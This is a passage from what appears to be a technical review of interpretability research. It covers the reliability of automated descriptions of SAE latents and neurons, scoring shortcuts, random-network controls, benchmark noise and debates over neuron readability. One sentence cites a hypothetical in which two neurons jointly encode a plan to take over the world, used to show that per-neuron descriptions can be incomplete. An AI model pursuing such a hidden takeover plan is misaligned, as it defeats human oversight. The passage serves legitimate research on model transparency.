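| Rule: the first text is active | 1, 1 | 0, 0 | 0 | 0.58 | 0.58 |
| Description: the word "bank" | 0, 10 | 0, 10 | 0.58 | 0 | 0.58 |
| Description: "bank" for the edge of a river | 0, 10 | 0, 0 | 0.67 | 0.33 | 1 |

The rule and the description "the word 'bank'" get the same score for opposite reasons. The rule identifies the right text without distinguishing between its tokens, whereas the description picks out the right token but does so in any text that contains it.

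A predictor that assigns every token in a text that text's true average scores exactly $\sqrt{B}$. This score averages 0.288 in OpenAI's data, well above GPT-4's.

Separating the between-text and within-text parts of the correlation can also show where an improvement comes from. Chen gave the same descriptions and texts to Jev, a commercial model that chooses between fixed answers instead of writing text. Jev's average correlation was 0.197, 0.037 higher than GPT-4's. Of this lead, 0.027 came from the between-text part and 0.010 from the within-text part. Jev was therefore better mainly at judging which texts activate a neuron.

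### Do judges use these cues?

Judges may not use a shortcut even when a test contains one. For 50 of the GPT-2 latents, Chen looked at the few texts on which the middle-token rule gives the wrong answer. Each of three judge models accepted 9 or 10 of its 11 activating texts with an unmarked middle token, and rejected all of its five non-activating texts with a marked one. The judges rarely followed the rule here, but 16 texts per judge is a small sample.

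They may still have used the number of marks, since their accuracy tended to be higher for latents on which the counting rule did well (rank correlation of about 0.3). But this could also be because latents with sharp, isolated activations are easier both for them and for the counting rule.

To remove the position cue, Chen cut 64-token passages from web text for 49 of the latents. Five passages per latent contained an activation at a random position, and five were random. The table compares simulation scores on these passages with scores on Neuronpedia's stored texts:

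| Predictor | Stored texts | Natural passages |
|---|---|---|
| Always the middle token | 0.720 | 0.003 |
| Jev with the real descriptions | 0.478 | 0.331 |
| Jev with shuffled descriptions | | 0.013 |
| Llama 3.1 8B with the real descriptions | 0.386 | 0.194 |
| Llama 3.1 8B with shuffled descriptions | | 0.019 |

On the stored texts, both models did worse than always choosing the middle token. On the natural passages, they did far better with the real descriptions than with descriptions of other latents, so they were using the content of the descriptions. Most of Jev's score there (0.285 of 0.331) came from the within-text part. The drop between the two columns is not entirely due to the cue, because the natural passages are also longer and include a larger share of random text.

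The cue may also have little effect on which latents score best. Jev's scores for the 49 latents on the two sets of texts had a rank correlation of 0.732. Its scores on the stored texts correlated less strongly, at 0.512, with those of the middle-token rule. Chen concluded that the cue had not been shown to reorder the latents. But the test could have missed a moderate effect, because when Chen tried it on artificial scores that mixed the cue with the natural scores, it detected a problem only once the cue's weight reached 0.6.

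The risk is greater for a judge trained on such texts. Chen trained a small model on Neuronpedia's texts to predict which tokens activate a latent. It scored 0.526 on new latents, but the same model trained without descriptions scored 0.438, which is 83% as high. On natural passages, the score of the model trained with descriptions fell to 0.193.

### Latents from random networks

A description can also be accurate and still say nothing about what the model has learned. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, trained SAEs on several versions of the Pythia models, which range from 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters:

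- the normal trained model
- the model with all its weights replaced by random numbers that have the same mean and variance
- the same random model, but with the trained token vectors
- the model as it was before training
- a control with the trained weights, but with a new random vector for a token each time it occurs

Llama 3.1 70B described 100 latents from each SAE and judged the descriptions by fuzzing. The random and untrained models scored much closer to the trained model than to the control, which scored near chance. In the largest model, the results for the trained and random versions overlapped. The difference was clearer in small models, and Bricken and colleagues had earlier found a clear difference in a one-layer model.

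The explanation is probably that even a random network turns the same word into similar vectors each time. An SAE can then find latents that fire on a single word, which are easy to describe. In the untrained version of the largest model, one latent fired on "trainers", whether the word meant tennis coaches, training equipment or running shoes. In the control, a word has no consistent vector, so the SAE can't find such latents.

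The scores for random networks are correct, since a description that says a latent fires on "trainers" does predict where it fires. But the high score is not evidence that the model has learned a concept.

To separate the two, Heap and colleagues measured how widely each latent's activation is spread over different tokens:

$$H = -\sum_t p_t \log_2 p_t$$

where $p_t$ is the share of the latent's total activation, across its top examples, that falls on token $t$. (The choice of base 2 only sets the unit.) A latent that fires only on "trainers" has an entropy of 0, and one that is equally active on eight different words has an entropy of 3. In trained models, the average entropy rose in later layers. In random ones it stayed low, and the latents with higher entropy tended to have poor descriptions. The trained model also had latents that fired on many different words and still had accurate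 descriptions.

This measure is only a rough sign of abstraction, because a latent that fires on eight unrelated words also has an entropy of 3. Heap and colleagues claim only that the average score can't show that SAEs find something in trained models, not that SAEs find nothing.

Heap and colleagues based their scoring on delphi, so their tests may have contained marking cues like those Chen found. If the judge had relied on these cues, the control should have scored well too. It scored near chance, which suggests that the judge mostly did not rely on them.

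### SAEs with random parts

Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, kept the trained model and randomised parts of the SAE instead. They trained three restricted SAEs on Gemma 2 2B:

- In one, the latents' output directions were random and never changed.
- In another, each output direction could change but had to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its random starting point.
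- In the third, the encoder weights were random and never changed, so that the SAE could learn only the activation thresholds and the output directions.

The paper reports a description score of 0.87 for the restricted SAEs, compared with 0.90 for fully trained ones. On a test of editing specific facts in the model, the restricted SAEs scored 0.73 and the fully trained ones 0.72. The paper concludes that the usual scores are not enough to establish that an SAE has found meaningful features.

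The restricted SAEs can still learn a great deal, which makes this result less surprising. Description scores depend on when a latent fires, which the encoder largely determines, and the encoder learned freely in two of the three versions. An output direction with a similarity of 0.8 to a random starting point can also have a similarity of 0.6 to a real feature at a right angle to it, far above the 0.02 or so that is typical of two random directions in Gemma's 2,304 dimensions.

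The frozen encoder is the stricter test because its latents respond to random directions in a trained model's activations, and such directions can produce clear patterns. Bolukbasi and colleagues found such patterns in the top examples for random directions in BERT.

### The effect of corpus and sampling

Researchers often use description scores to compare kinds of SAE. *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow* tests how much the scores depend on the procedure instead. The researchers aimed for about 250 latents per experiment, from Pythia-160M and the Swiss model Apertus-8B. They changed one thing at a time:

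- the corpus (two collections of general text, Wikipedia and computer code)
- the random draw of ten activating examples from the 100 strongest
- the describing model
- the wording of the description, with the meaning unchanged
- the kind of SAE

The judge model stayed the same. This table shows the share of the variation in scores that came from each source for Pythia-160M. Purity, a measure from FADE, tests whether only texts that fit the description activate the latent strongly.

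| Score | Corpus | Draw | Describing model | Wording | Kind of SAE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simulation | 38% | 50% | 5% | 4% | 2% |
| Detection | 60% | 20% | 11% | 8% | 1% |
| Fuzzing | 48% | 11% | 11% | 29% | 0% |
| Purity | 24% | 63% | 7% | 7% | 0% |

The paper's main text gives somewhat different figures for simulation (59% for the draw and less than 7% for the kind of SAE), but the conclusion is the same. In Apertus-8B, the kind of SAE mattered more for detection, accounting for 15%, though the corpus still accounted for 46%.

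Changing the corpus can legitimately change the scores, since Wikipedia contains little text that would activate a latent for Python code. But the scores also changed between the Pile and C4, which both contain general text.

The random draw strongly affected the scores of individual latents, although it should not have mattered. For one latent, five draws led to almost identical descriptions, but the simulation score ranged from −0.177 to 0.729. The test texts must have caused most of this difference. Someone who used these scores to pick the best latents would choose different ones with each draw. From one draw to the next, the top ten by simulation, detection or purity overlapped about as much as two random lists of ten from about 240 latents, or less. Such random lists would share 0.4 latents on average.

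However, the experiment may overstate the effect of chance. The average simulation score over all Pythia latents was 0.522 in one draw and −0.124 in another. With 239 latents, independent random draws should change the average by only a few hundredths. Something must have shifted the scores of many latents at once, possibly a difference in how the five tests were built.

The researchers also measured reliability with the intraclass correlation, the share of the total variance that comes from lasting differences between latents:

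$$\mathrm{ICC} = \frac{\sigma^2_{\text{between}}}{\sigma^2_{\text{between}} + \sigma^2_{\text{within}}}$$

If latents' true scores have a variance of 0.03 and repeated tests of the same latent add a variance of 0.01, the ICC is 0.75. For Pythia-160M, rewording the descriptions gave an ICC of 0.86 for simulation and 0.82 for detection, so neither score depended much on the exact wording. The ICC for fuzzing was only 0.24, and the researchers advise against using fuzzing alone. But their average fuzzing scores were between 0.53 and 0.57, barely above chance (0.5), and a test that hardly works for any latent can't rank them reliably. Fuzzing worked much better in other studies, so the problem may be specific to their version.

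### How reliable are SAE benchmarks?

A score can be unreliable for single latents and still have a stable average. In May 2026, Chanin (2026), in *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, ran SAEBench five times on the same SAE for Gemma 2 2B, with a different random seed each time. The interpretability score averaged 0.839 with a standard deviation $s$ of 0.004. For two SAEs with one run each, the smallest difference that is reliable at the 95% level is

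$$t\,\sqrt{2}\,s = 2.78 \times 1.41 \times 0.004 \approx 0.016$$

where $t$ allows for having estimated $s$ from only five runs. A difference of 0.03 would therefore be larger than the noise from running the benchmark.

But that would not show that one kind of SAE is better, because training the same kind twice also gives different results. Chanin trained four variants of one SAE design, three times each, and ran the benchmark at ten points during training. Most of the benchmark's measures varied more between training runs and between points in training than between variants. Only seven of the 34 measures reliably distinguished the variants, and the interpretability score was not one of them. Four of the seven were basic measures of reconstruction.

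The benchmark's measures tended to agree on which SAE was best when the SAEs were very different, with an average rank correlation of 0.44. For the similar variants, the correlation was only 0.08, so a researcher could find support for almost any of them by choosing which measure to use.

Two measures had a more serious problem. Both remove latents linked to a concept and check how this affects a classifier. When 500 latents were removed, both scores fell as the SAEs trained, which would imply that an untrained SAE is better. Chanin advises against using either measure.

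Chanin also checked some measures against known features, using SAEs trained on artificial vectors made from those features. The interpretability score could not be checked this way, because the artificial data contain no text to describe. The repeated runs therefore show that this score is precise, but not that it measures the right thing.

### Massive activations and the first token

In many language models, a few tokens have extremely large values in a few coordinates of the residual stream. These massive activations often occur on the first token, and attention heads direct excess attention to such tokens.

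A small mistake in preparing the texts can ruin a test. The SAE for GPT-2 small that Chen studied needs a start-of-text marker before each text. Without it, the first real word takes over the marker's role. That word's vector was 29.4 times as long as the median for other tokens, and it typically received 84% of the total activation of all latents. Activations calculated without the marker had a median correlation of 0.082 with those on Neuronpedia, compared with 0.978 when the marker was included. Anyone who forgot the marker would mostly be describing and scoring a token's position instead of its meaning.

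In November 2026, Delisle and Tan (2026), in *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, showed that massive activations also distort how researchers judge SAEs and choose latents. In the middle layers of ten models, 70% to 99.9% of the variance in the activations lay along a single direction. If $w$ is that direction's share of the variance, the fraction of variance that an SAE leaves unexplained is

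$$U = w\,U_1 + (1 - w)\,U_{\text{rest}}$$

where $U_1$ is the fraction left unexplained along the dominant direction, and $U_{\text{rest}}$ is the fraction left unexplained elsewhere. Suppose $w$ is 0.97, and an SAE reconstructs the dominant direction perfectly but misses 20% of the rest. Then $U$ is 0.03 × 0.2 = 0.006, so the SAE appears to explain 99.4% of the variance. The SAEs that Delisle and Tan trained on Qwen 2.5 7B explained 99.96% of the variance in total, but left 33% of the variance outside the dominant direction unexplained.

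Good reconstruction can be misleading even without massive activations. Korznikov and colleagues trained four kinds of SAE on artificial vectors made from 3,200 known features, some much rarer than others. All four explained about 71% of the variance, but three recovered only 7% to 9% of the features, and nearly all of those were common ones.

Massive activations also affect which latents seem important. Researchers often rank latents by how much removing each one worsens the model's predictions, then describe those at the top. In GPT-2, 47 of the top 50 latents had no close match in an SAE trained from a different random start, compared with about 27 of 50 random latents. An SAE can build the dominant direction from many combinations of latents, and each training run finds a different one. Removing one of these latents upsets the balance between the others, so it looks important.

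Such latents also tend to have poor descriptions. Delisle and Tan removed the dominant direction from the activations before training the SAE and added it back to the SAE's output. For the 100 most important latents in Pythia-1.4B, this raised the average description score (an AUC, where 0.5 is chance) from 0.551 to 0.732. When the describing model and the judge swapped roles, the score rose from 0.669 to 0.743. Scores also rose in five other models, including GPT-2 and Qwen 2.5 7B, but fell in Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 2 2B. In the affected models, a researcher who saw low scores for the standard SAE could conclude that the most important latents have no clear meaning, when the ranking has selected the wrong latents.

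Another remedy, which needs no retraining, is to exclude from the ranking any latents that partly align with the dominant direction. This removed at most 4% of latents, and 77.5% to 96% of the new top 50 then had a match in another training run. Ignoring the first token is simpler but less dependable. It reduced the dominant direction's share of the variance from 97% to 3% in Llama 3.1 8B, but the share stayed at 99.7% in Qwen 2.5 7B.

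The Gemma 2 models, which much of the research in this field relies on, are less affected. Their most important latents usually had a match in another run even without the correction.

### Controls for description scores

These results call for several controls:

- Score some simple rules that ignore the description on the same texts, and report the best one next to the judge's score. Chen counts a score as evidence about a description only if the judge beats every such rule. This takes almost no compute.
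- Give the judge the descriptions of other latents. Its score should fall to chance, and if it doesn't, the judge is using something else. Passing this test does not show that a description is precise, because the description of a random other latent is usually easy to reject.
- Cut texts at random positions around the activation, and include the start-of-text marker if the SAE was trained with it.
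- Mark non-activating texts in the same way as activating ones. The simplest method is to copy the marks from a random activating text of the same length.
- Repeat the test with several random draws. *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow* recommends an ICC of at least 0.5 and an overlap between the top latents of at least twice the chance level. To compare kinds of SAE, researchers also need to train each kind several times.
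- Run the same procedure on a randomised version of the model, and report how many different tokens the latents respond to. This takes the most compute, because it requires training another SAE.

One can calculate how much the marks give away. The best balanced accuracy for any rule that sees only the marks is

$$\mathrm{BA}_{\max} = \tfrac{1}{2}\,(1 + \mathrm{TV})$$

where TV, the total variation distance, measures how much the marks differ between the two groups of texts. Suppose 80% of activating texts have one mark and 20% have two, while 30% of non-activating texts have one and 70% have two. For a rule that sees only the number of marks, TV is 0.8 − 0.3 = 0.5, so the best possible score is 0.75. Copying the marks from activating texts makes TV zero on average, and no such rule can then be expected to beat 0.5. Chen proved this but did not build a test with matched marks, so no one yet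 knows how the judges' fuzzing scores would change.

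## Are SAE latents easier to read than neurons?

In tests from 2023 and 2024, SAE latents were much easier than neurons for people and judge models to read. In October and November 2026, the company Goodfire reported that neurons in large recent models are far easier to read than those tests suggested. But its headline results cover only neurons, so they don't show whether SAE latents or neurons are easier to read.

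### The case for latents

Bricken and colleagues compared neurons and latents in their one-layer model. A rater saw text samples from several parts of each unit's activation range, along with the tokens it promotes, without knowing which units were neurons. The rater scored each unit out of 14, with higher scores for explanations that were confident, specific and consistent with the samples. The median score was 12 for latents and 0 for neurons, meaning the rater could not form any hypothesis about the typical neuron.

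An automated comparison also found latents easier to interpret than neurons. Claude described each unit from examples that activate it, then used the description to predict the unit's activations on new text. Its predictions were significantly better for latents. Claude also used the descriptions to predict which tokens each unit promotes, and was right 74% of the time for latents and 58% for neurons, compared with 50% expected by chance.

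Even with a median of 0, nearly half of the neurons could have high scores, so some may be readable. *Anthropic's SoLU (Softmax Linear Unit)* reports that in an earlier Anthropic study, blinded raters quickly found a hypothesis for 35% of ordinary MLP neurons. Replacing the activation function raised this to 60%, so readability also depends on a model's design.

Paulo, Mallen and colleagues found that latents were also much more interpretable than neurons in larger models, even when the researchers kept only the most active neurons on each token. But in Gur-Arieh and colleagues' tests on Llama 3.1 8B, neurons scored higher on the input test and latents scored higher on the output test. The neurons and latents came from different parts of two versions of the model, so this is not a direct comparison either.

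### Cammarata's argument

On 15 October 2026, Nick Cammarata argued in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that researchers had misread the evidence for superposition, the idea that networks pack unrelated features into the same neurons. Cammarata started OpenAI's 2023 project on describing neurons and now works at Goodfire.

He thinks most neurons with several meanings started with one and extended it to related cases during training. He calls this recursive generalisation. One neuron first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and finally "do it yourself", which does not contain "iy". Someone who saw only the first and last stages would think the neuron had two unrelated meanings.

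The best-known polysemantic neuron, in the image model InceptionV1, responds to cat faces and the fronts of cars. Cammarata now thinks it detects a V shape. IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean' Says the Researcher* reports that the neuron also responds to fox faces and V-shaped flames, while rounded shapes have the opposite effect. Cammarata also retrained InceptionV1 with ordinary improvements to its architecture, keeping the size and training data the same. The share of last-layer neurons that were interpretable rose from almost none to 99% to 100%.

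For language models, he reports a preliminary audit of Qwen3-32B. It counts "poles", because a neuron in this model can have strongly positive or strongly negative activations, and the two may mean different things:

| Result of the audit | Share of neuron poles |
|---|---|
| One main job, often with small related offshoots | About 90% |
| Two related jobs | About 7% |
| Not yet understood | About 2–4% |

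Cammarata's 2023 project found only about 1.7% of neurons in GPT-2 XL interpretable by its most generous measure. GPT-2 XL is a much older model, so the increase to 90% could be due to the model, the tools or the criterion. Hindustan Times' *AI models may not be so opaque after all* reports that Cammarata now estimates that about 70% of 500 random neurons in GPT-2 XL have one main meaning. The sampling error is only about 4 percentage points, so the change of model can't explain most of the increase.

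The change in criterion can explain the increase from 1.7% to 90%. The 2023 project scored how well automatic descriptions predicted a neuron's activations, while the new figure is based on judgements of whether a neuron has one main meaning. A neuron can have one meaning and still be hard to predict. The blogger thezvi also points out that the two figures are not directly comparable, though he considers the work solid and important.

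### Sparse neurons in a larger model

*Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), published on 10 November, is a more technical study of Qwen3.6-35B-A3B. This mixture-of-experts (MoE) model sends each token through only some of its groups of neurons.

Each neuron multiplies two numbers:

$$a = \mathrm{SiLU}(g \cdot x)\,(u \cdot x), \qquad \mathrm{SiLU}(z) = \frac{z}{1 + e^{-z}}$$

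Here $x$ is the input vector, and $g$ and $u$ are the neuron's two sets of weights. The first factor works as a gate, which is nearly closed when $g \cdot x$ is clearly negative:

| $g \cdot x$ | $u \cdot x$ | Activation |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 3 | 11.8 |
| 4 | −3 | −11.8 |
| −4 | 3 | −0.2 |
| −4 | −3 | 0.2 |

The neuron then multiplies a fixed output vector by its activation $a$ and adds the result to the residual stream, so a strongly negative activation adds a vector in the opposite direction.

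When Tigges and colleagues set the weakest 92.2% of the MoE neuron activations to zero in each forward pass, the model's loss rose by only 2.9%. They found that a neuron has most of its influence when its activation is above its 97th percentile or below its 3rd. If this is right, a description of a neuron's strong activations covers most of what it does.

### From subcircuits to modes

Tigges and colleagues group a neuron's activations by what the neuron computes. The topic of the text is only a secondary question. Their method works roughly like this:

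1. Find texts that activate the neuron strongly.
2. For each activation, trace which earlier neurons caused it and which later neurons used its output. These neurons and their connections form a subcircuit.
3. Work out what the neuron does in each subcircuit.
4. Cluster similar subcircuits into "modes", each of which is one computational role.
5. Measure how much each mode matters causally.
6. Have an AI agent run experiments on the neuron and write a short description of it.

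Two texts on different subjects can belong to the same mode if the same earlier neurons activate the neuron in both cases and its output is used in the same way. Most neurons had only one mode, or one that mattered far more than the rest. Others had a few, and Tigges and colleagues accept that some neurons are genuinely polysemantic.

One example is a neuron for Colorado that also responds, rarely, to tornadoes. A short list of its top examples might miss the tornado cases. It is also debatable whether the neuron has one meaning or two, since "Colorado" and "tornado" both end in "ado".

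They tested the agents' descriptions in several ways:

| Test | Result |
|---|---|
| A judge predicts whether the neuron fires in a passage, compared with random text | 95% accuracy |
| A judge simulates the neuron's strong activations, token by token | Recovers 73% of the restorable damage from removing the neuron |
| A model writes texts from the description | Stronger activations than any in a corpus of 10 billion tokens |

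The simulation test differs from the correlation described earlier, because it measures the effect on the model. If $L_{\text{removed}}$ is the loss without the neuron, $L_{\text{simulated}}$ the loss with the simulated activations in its place, and $L_{\text{best}}$ the lowest loss that a replacement could achieve, the score is

$$R = \frac{L_{\text{removed}} - L_{\text{simulated}}}{L_{\text{removed}} - L_{\text{best}}}$$

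Suppose removing a neuron raises the loss by 0.010, and the best replacement could undo 0.008 of that. A score of 73% means the simulation undoes about 0.0058, or 58% of the total damage. The test is still demanding, because the judge has to get the size of the activations roughly right as well as their location.

### Do the weak activations matter?

Goodfire's results and the 2023 ratings partly cover different activation strengths. In 2023, Bricken and colleagues showed their rater samples from the whole range, and they warned that a neuron's other meanings often appear only at lower activations. Tigges and colleagues at Goodfire focus on strong activations, where their descriptions are most precise.

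The range is still much wider than a list of top examples. Over a million tokens, the highest and lowest 3% of a neuron's activations cover 60,000 tokens.

The small rise in loss is good evidence that the weak activations matter little on average, but they could still matter a lot for a few tokens. If the loss was 2, a 2.9% increase adds 0.058. This could mean that the model gives each correct token about 6% less probability, or that 99% of tokens are unaffected and the loss on the other 1% rises by 5.8, which makes each of those correct tokens about 330 times less likely.

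Some weak activations do seem to matter. Tigges and colleagues discuss restoring the model's reasoning with "double-negative" activations, apparently meaning ones where both factors are negative, as in the last row of the table above. These are usually small because the gate is nearly closed, so removing small activations would remove many of them.

The research on SoLU suggests another way strong activations could mislead. Under one hypothesis, features that align with single neurons dominate the activations, while other features have a large effect only when no aligned feature is present. Someone who looks only at strong activations would then see neurons that look easy to interpret and miss the other features.

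Cammarata's experience is more reassuring. A neuron for the *Titanic* responds weakly to other voyages and to steam engines, and one for Donald Trump responds weakly to MAGA hats and people related to him. In these cases, the weak activations broaden the concept without introducing an unrelated one. He says that, counting only strong activations, about 97% of the neurons he examined closely are not arbitrary mixtures of concepts, though the samples were small.

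In a layer of 5,000 neurons, keeping 7.8% of the activations would still leave about 390 to read per token. SAEs often use fewer than 100 latents per token, although their reconstruction also has errors. So even if individual neurons are as easy to read as latents, explaining one prediction could require reading more of them.

### What counts as one concept?

Neel Nanda, who leads interpretability research at Google DeepMind, called Cammarata's essay interesting but "not a significant update to the big picture of interpretability". According to IBTimes UK, he thinks the essay is too loose about what counts as a single meaning, and that several of its examples still look polysemantic.

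Some unifying descriptions are easy to check. Thezvi recounts that Cammarata found a neuron that fired on "pr", on encoded web addresses and on Bengali text. The mixture looked arbitrary until he decoded the addresses and found words containing "pr". If this explanation is right, encoded addresses without "pr" should not activate the neuron.

Other unifying descriptions are so broad that they predict little. "Things with a pointed outline" could cover a large share of all pictures. With enough effort, someone may find a phrase to fit almost any set of examples, so a useful description also has to exclude texts that don't activate the neuron.

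Cammarata accepts that the percentages depend on choices such as whether to count related idioms in two languages as one thing. Counting poles rather than neurons also affects the figure. If 90% of poles have one main job and a neuron's two poles are independent, only 81% of neurons have one main job at each pole, and those two jobs may differ.

How readable a neuron seems also depends on whether we look at its inputs or its outputs. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, a study from the Anthropic Fellows Program, Shone and Dunlap (2026) looked at what neurons contribute to the output. One neuron in Llama 3.1 8B Instruct promotes "John" both in a prompt about John the Ripper, a password-cracking program, and in one about who wrote the fourth Gospel. Its inputs have almost nothing in common, but its effect is the same. An automatic description of when the neuron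 activates does not mention "John".

In the cases they sampled, a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once at most about 1% of the time. This is strong evidence that neurons' outputs are readable, but it doesn't contradict the 2023 ratings, because a neuron with a single clear output can still fire on many unrelated texts.

Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, also tested neurons for detecting harmful text and steering models. Neurons were usually worse detectors than classifiers trained on labelled examples, but better than keyword search. They steered models about as well as trained methods.

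### Easy tests and expensive descriptions

The 95% accuracy comes from a comparison with random text, which rarely contains near misses. For a neuron that rarely fires, this accuracy would also produce mostly false positives. Suppose a neuron fires strongly in one passage out of 1,000, and the judge is right about 95% of both activating and random passages. Among 1,000 passages, the judge would usually find the activating one but would also wrongly select about 50 others, so only about 2% of the selected passages would activate the neuron.

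Texts that exceed the corpus maximum don't show that a description is complete. For the Colorado neuron, a text full of references to Colorado might exceed the maximum even if the description left out tornadoes.

The descriptions also took far more effort than older ones. In the 2023 studies, a language model read some examples and wrote a description in one attempt, while Goodfire's agents could design experiments and revise their ideas. Goodfire's *You and Your Research Agent* (October 2025) had predicted that researchers could make models more interpretable by using more compute.

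Han and colleagues showed with their agent that latents benefit from this effort too. So comparing new descriptions of neurons with old descriptions of latents would credit neurons with an improvement that came from the agents.

These are the main differences between the two studies:

| | Bricken and colleagues, 2023 | Tigges and colleagues, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Model | One layer with 512 neurons | Qwen3.6-35B-A3B |
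| Activations | Whole range | Mainly the strongest |
| Description | A person or Claude, from examples | Agents that run experiments |
| Main criterion | A clear pattern in the texts and promoted tokens | A small number of computational roles |

The choice of model may explain part of the difference. Cammarata argues that larger networks have room for narrower neurons, so one neuron for many kinds of car can become several neurons for specific cars. He found similar results in models with trillions of parameters, including Kimi K3. Older evidence from image models fits the idea that early networks were harder to read. *Neuron-Based Explanations of Neural Networks Sacrifice Completeness and Interpretability* found that neurons in AlexNet, an early image model, gave less complete and less interpretable explanations than principal components (the directions along which activations vary most).

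### Can readable neurons give a complete picture?

OpenAI staff were among the most enthusiastic about Cammarata's essay. Dean W. Ball suggested that the day it was published might be one of the most important in the history of deep learning. According to The Information's *The Controversial AI Interpretability Research that Caught Sam Altman’s Eye*, OpenAI had been in talks with Goodfire about an acquisition or partnership, so this praise may not be entirely independent. Many interpretability researchers, including Leo Gao, were more reserved.

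Nanda's main concern is that descriptions of individual neurons may be incomplete. In his example, reported by Hindustan Times, a neuron for pointed objects and a neuron for socks could, when they fire together, be part of a plan to take over the world. Both neurons' descriptions would be correct, but neither would mention the plan. The same objection applies to SAE latents. Tracing subcircuits could help because it shows which neurons work together, but only on the texts that researchers examine.

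*Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability* (testingthewaters, 2026), a reply to Goodfire on the forum LessWrong, notes that one purpose of interpretability is to anticipate harmful behaviour in situations that no one has tested. A neuron can have one mode in ordinary text and another in a rare situation. Bolukbasi and colleagues found this problem in BERT, where the same neuron had different patterns in different corpora. A corpus of 10 billion tokens makes a missing mode less likely but can't rule one out.

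### Comparing neurons with random directions

To test whether a neuron is a special unit, researchers need to apply the same procedure to random directions, which mix many neurons in arbitrary proportions. Even a perfect description of the neuron would not be enough, because random directions might also have few modes and accurate descriptions. The method would then be finding patterns that exist in almost any direction.

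This has happened before, both with the top examples for random directions in BERT and with Korznikov and colleagues' partly random SAEs.

Tigges and colleagues include random-direction baselines in their analysis of computational roles, which is the right control for their claim about modes. Their headline figures of 95% and 73% are for neurons alone. Showing that neurons are better than other directions would require the same control.

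One reason to expect neurons to do better than random directions is that the gate acts on each neuron separately, so each has its own incoming weights and output vector. A random direction has the connections of all the neurons it mixes, so its subcircuit should be much less tidy.

A direction that mixes many neurons may still have top examples that look clean. If it gives each of 10,000 neurons a weight of about 0.01, a neuron with an activation of 500 adds 5 to the direction's value, while one with an activation of 1 adds 0.01. The direction's highest values may therefore come from a few neurons that fire very strongly, and a reader would see those neurons' meanings. A good test should also use the direction's moderate activations.

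### What a fair test would hold constant

A fair test would use one MLP layer of one large model and compare its neurons, the latents of an SAE trained on those neurons' activations, and random directions in the same space. It would keep these things the same for all three:

- **How often a unit counts as active.** Researchers could set thresholds so that every unit is active on, say, 0.1% of tokens, and treat the positive and negative sides of neurons and random directions separately. Otherwise they might compare the top 3% of a neuron's activations with a latent that fires on only 0.003% of tokens.
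- **The range of activations.** Each unit needs examples from strong, medium and weak bands, with a separate score for each band.
- **The effort.** The same agent should describe every unit with the same number of experiments and tokens, without knowing which kind of unit it is.
- **The test texts.** All units need near misses as well as random texts, from several corpora.
- **The definition of one concept.** Researchers should fix it in advance and try it on artificial units that combine the examples of two random neurons. If the agent often finds "one concept" in these mixtures, the definition is too loose.
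- **The number of units per token.** Researchers could keep the 50 strongest neurons, latents or random directions on each token and measure how much the model's loss rises, then repeat this with 100 and 400.

The test should also include several SAEs from separate training runs, because latents can differ from one run to the next.

The last comparison matters because neurons and latents could have different advantages. If their descriptions were equally accurate but the model needed 400 neurons or 50 latents to keep the same loss, latents would give a shorter explanation. Neurons, however, are part of the model itself, so explaining them requires no second network.

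## Do these visualisations help anyone predict or discover something?

Some visualisations do. In experiments on image models, people who saw images that activate a unit could usually predict its response to new ones. For language models, there are only a few small studies with people, plus some larger tests in which AI agents use the tools.

A method can score well even when its descriptions are false. *How robust are natural language autoencoders* reports an extreme case, in which a Natural Language Autoencoder (NLA) began training from entirely implausible statements. It rebuilt activation vectors from its descriptions nearly as well as usual, but 99.3% of its statements were implausible.

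People can like a visualisation that doesn't help them discover anything. The students who tried ConceptViz liked it, but Li and colleagues did not report whether it helped the students find better latents. In *Exploring Text Classification Models with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), participants had 30 minutes to explore a news article classifier, with open questions such as which latents go with the label "Sports". Sessions like this show how people use a tool, but not how often they reach a correct conclusion.

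In a stronger test, people or agents use the visualisation to predict a case they have not seen, or to find a checkable fact they did not know. Others attempt the same task without the visualisation, and the benefit is the difference between the two groups' results.

### Predicting what activates an image unit

Borowski, Zimmermann and colleagues (2020), in *Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization*, ran such a test on InceptionV1. Participants saw nine images that strongly activate a unit and nine that activate it very little, then chose which of two new photographs activates it strongly. They were right 82% of the time when the examples were optimised images, 92% when they were ordinary photographs, and close to chance (50%) when there were no examples. They also answered about 3.7 seconds faster with ordinary photographs than with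 optimised images.

This first experiment had only ten participants, but in a second with 23, photographs again did better than optimised images (91% against 72%). Experts did no better than laypeople. Showing weakly activating images as well as strongly activating ones tended to help, especially with photographs.

Photographs may have had an advantage because the test images were photographs too. Borowski and colleagues reply that the purpose is to explain how units behave on natural images. The questions were also easy, since the two test photographs came from opposite ends of the unit's range.

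Zimmermann, Borowski and colleagues (2021), in *How Well do Feature Visualizations Support Causal Understanding of CNN Activations?*, made the task harder. If optimised images isolate what causes a unit to fire, as their supporters argue, they should help people predict what happens when part of a photograph is covered. The researchers took a photograph that strongly activates a unit and made two copies, each with a plain square covering a different place. One square lowered the activation as much as possible and the other as little as possible. Participants had to choose the copy that activated the unit more.

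| What participants or rules used | Correct |
|---|---|
| No example images | 60% |
| Optimised images | 67% |
| Photographs, partly blurred photographs, or a mixture of photographs and optimised images | 66% to 67% |
| A rule that keeps the main object visible | 63% |
| A rule that covers the area with less contrast | 63% |

With the optimised images, participants scored 17 points above chance but only 7 points higher than with no examples. Photographs helped about as much. Carelessness does not explain the low scores, because two of the researchers took the test themselves and scored only 1 to 6 points higher.

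### A test with edited images

In *From Activation to Intervention*, Gu, Beattie and colleagues (2026) ran a similar test with the model GPT-5.6-Terra in place of people. The model had to predict which of two similar images activates an SAE latent more. The latents came from two image encoders, DINOv3 and SigLIP 2, and the images came from four datasets.

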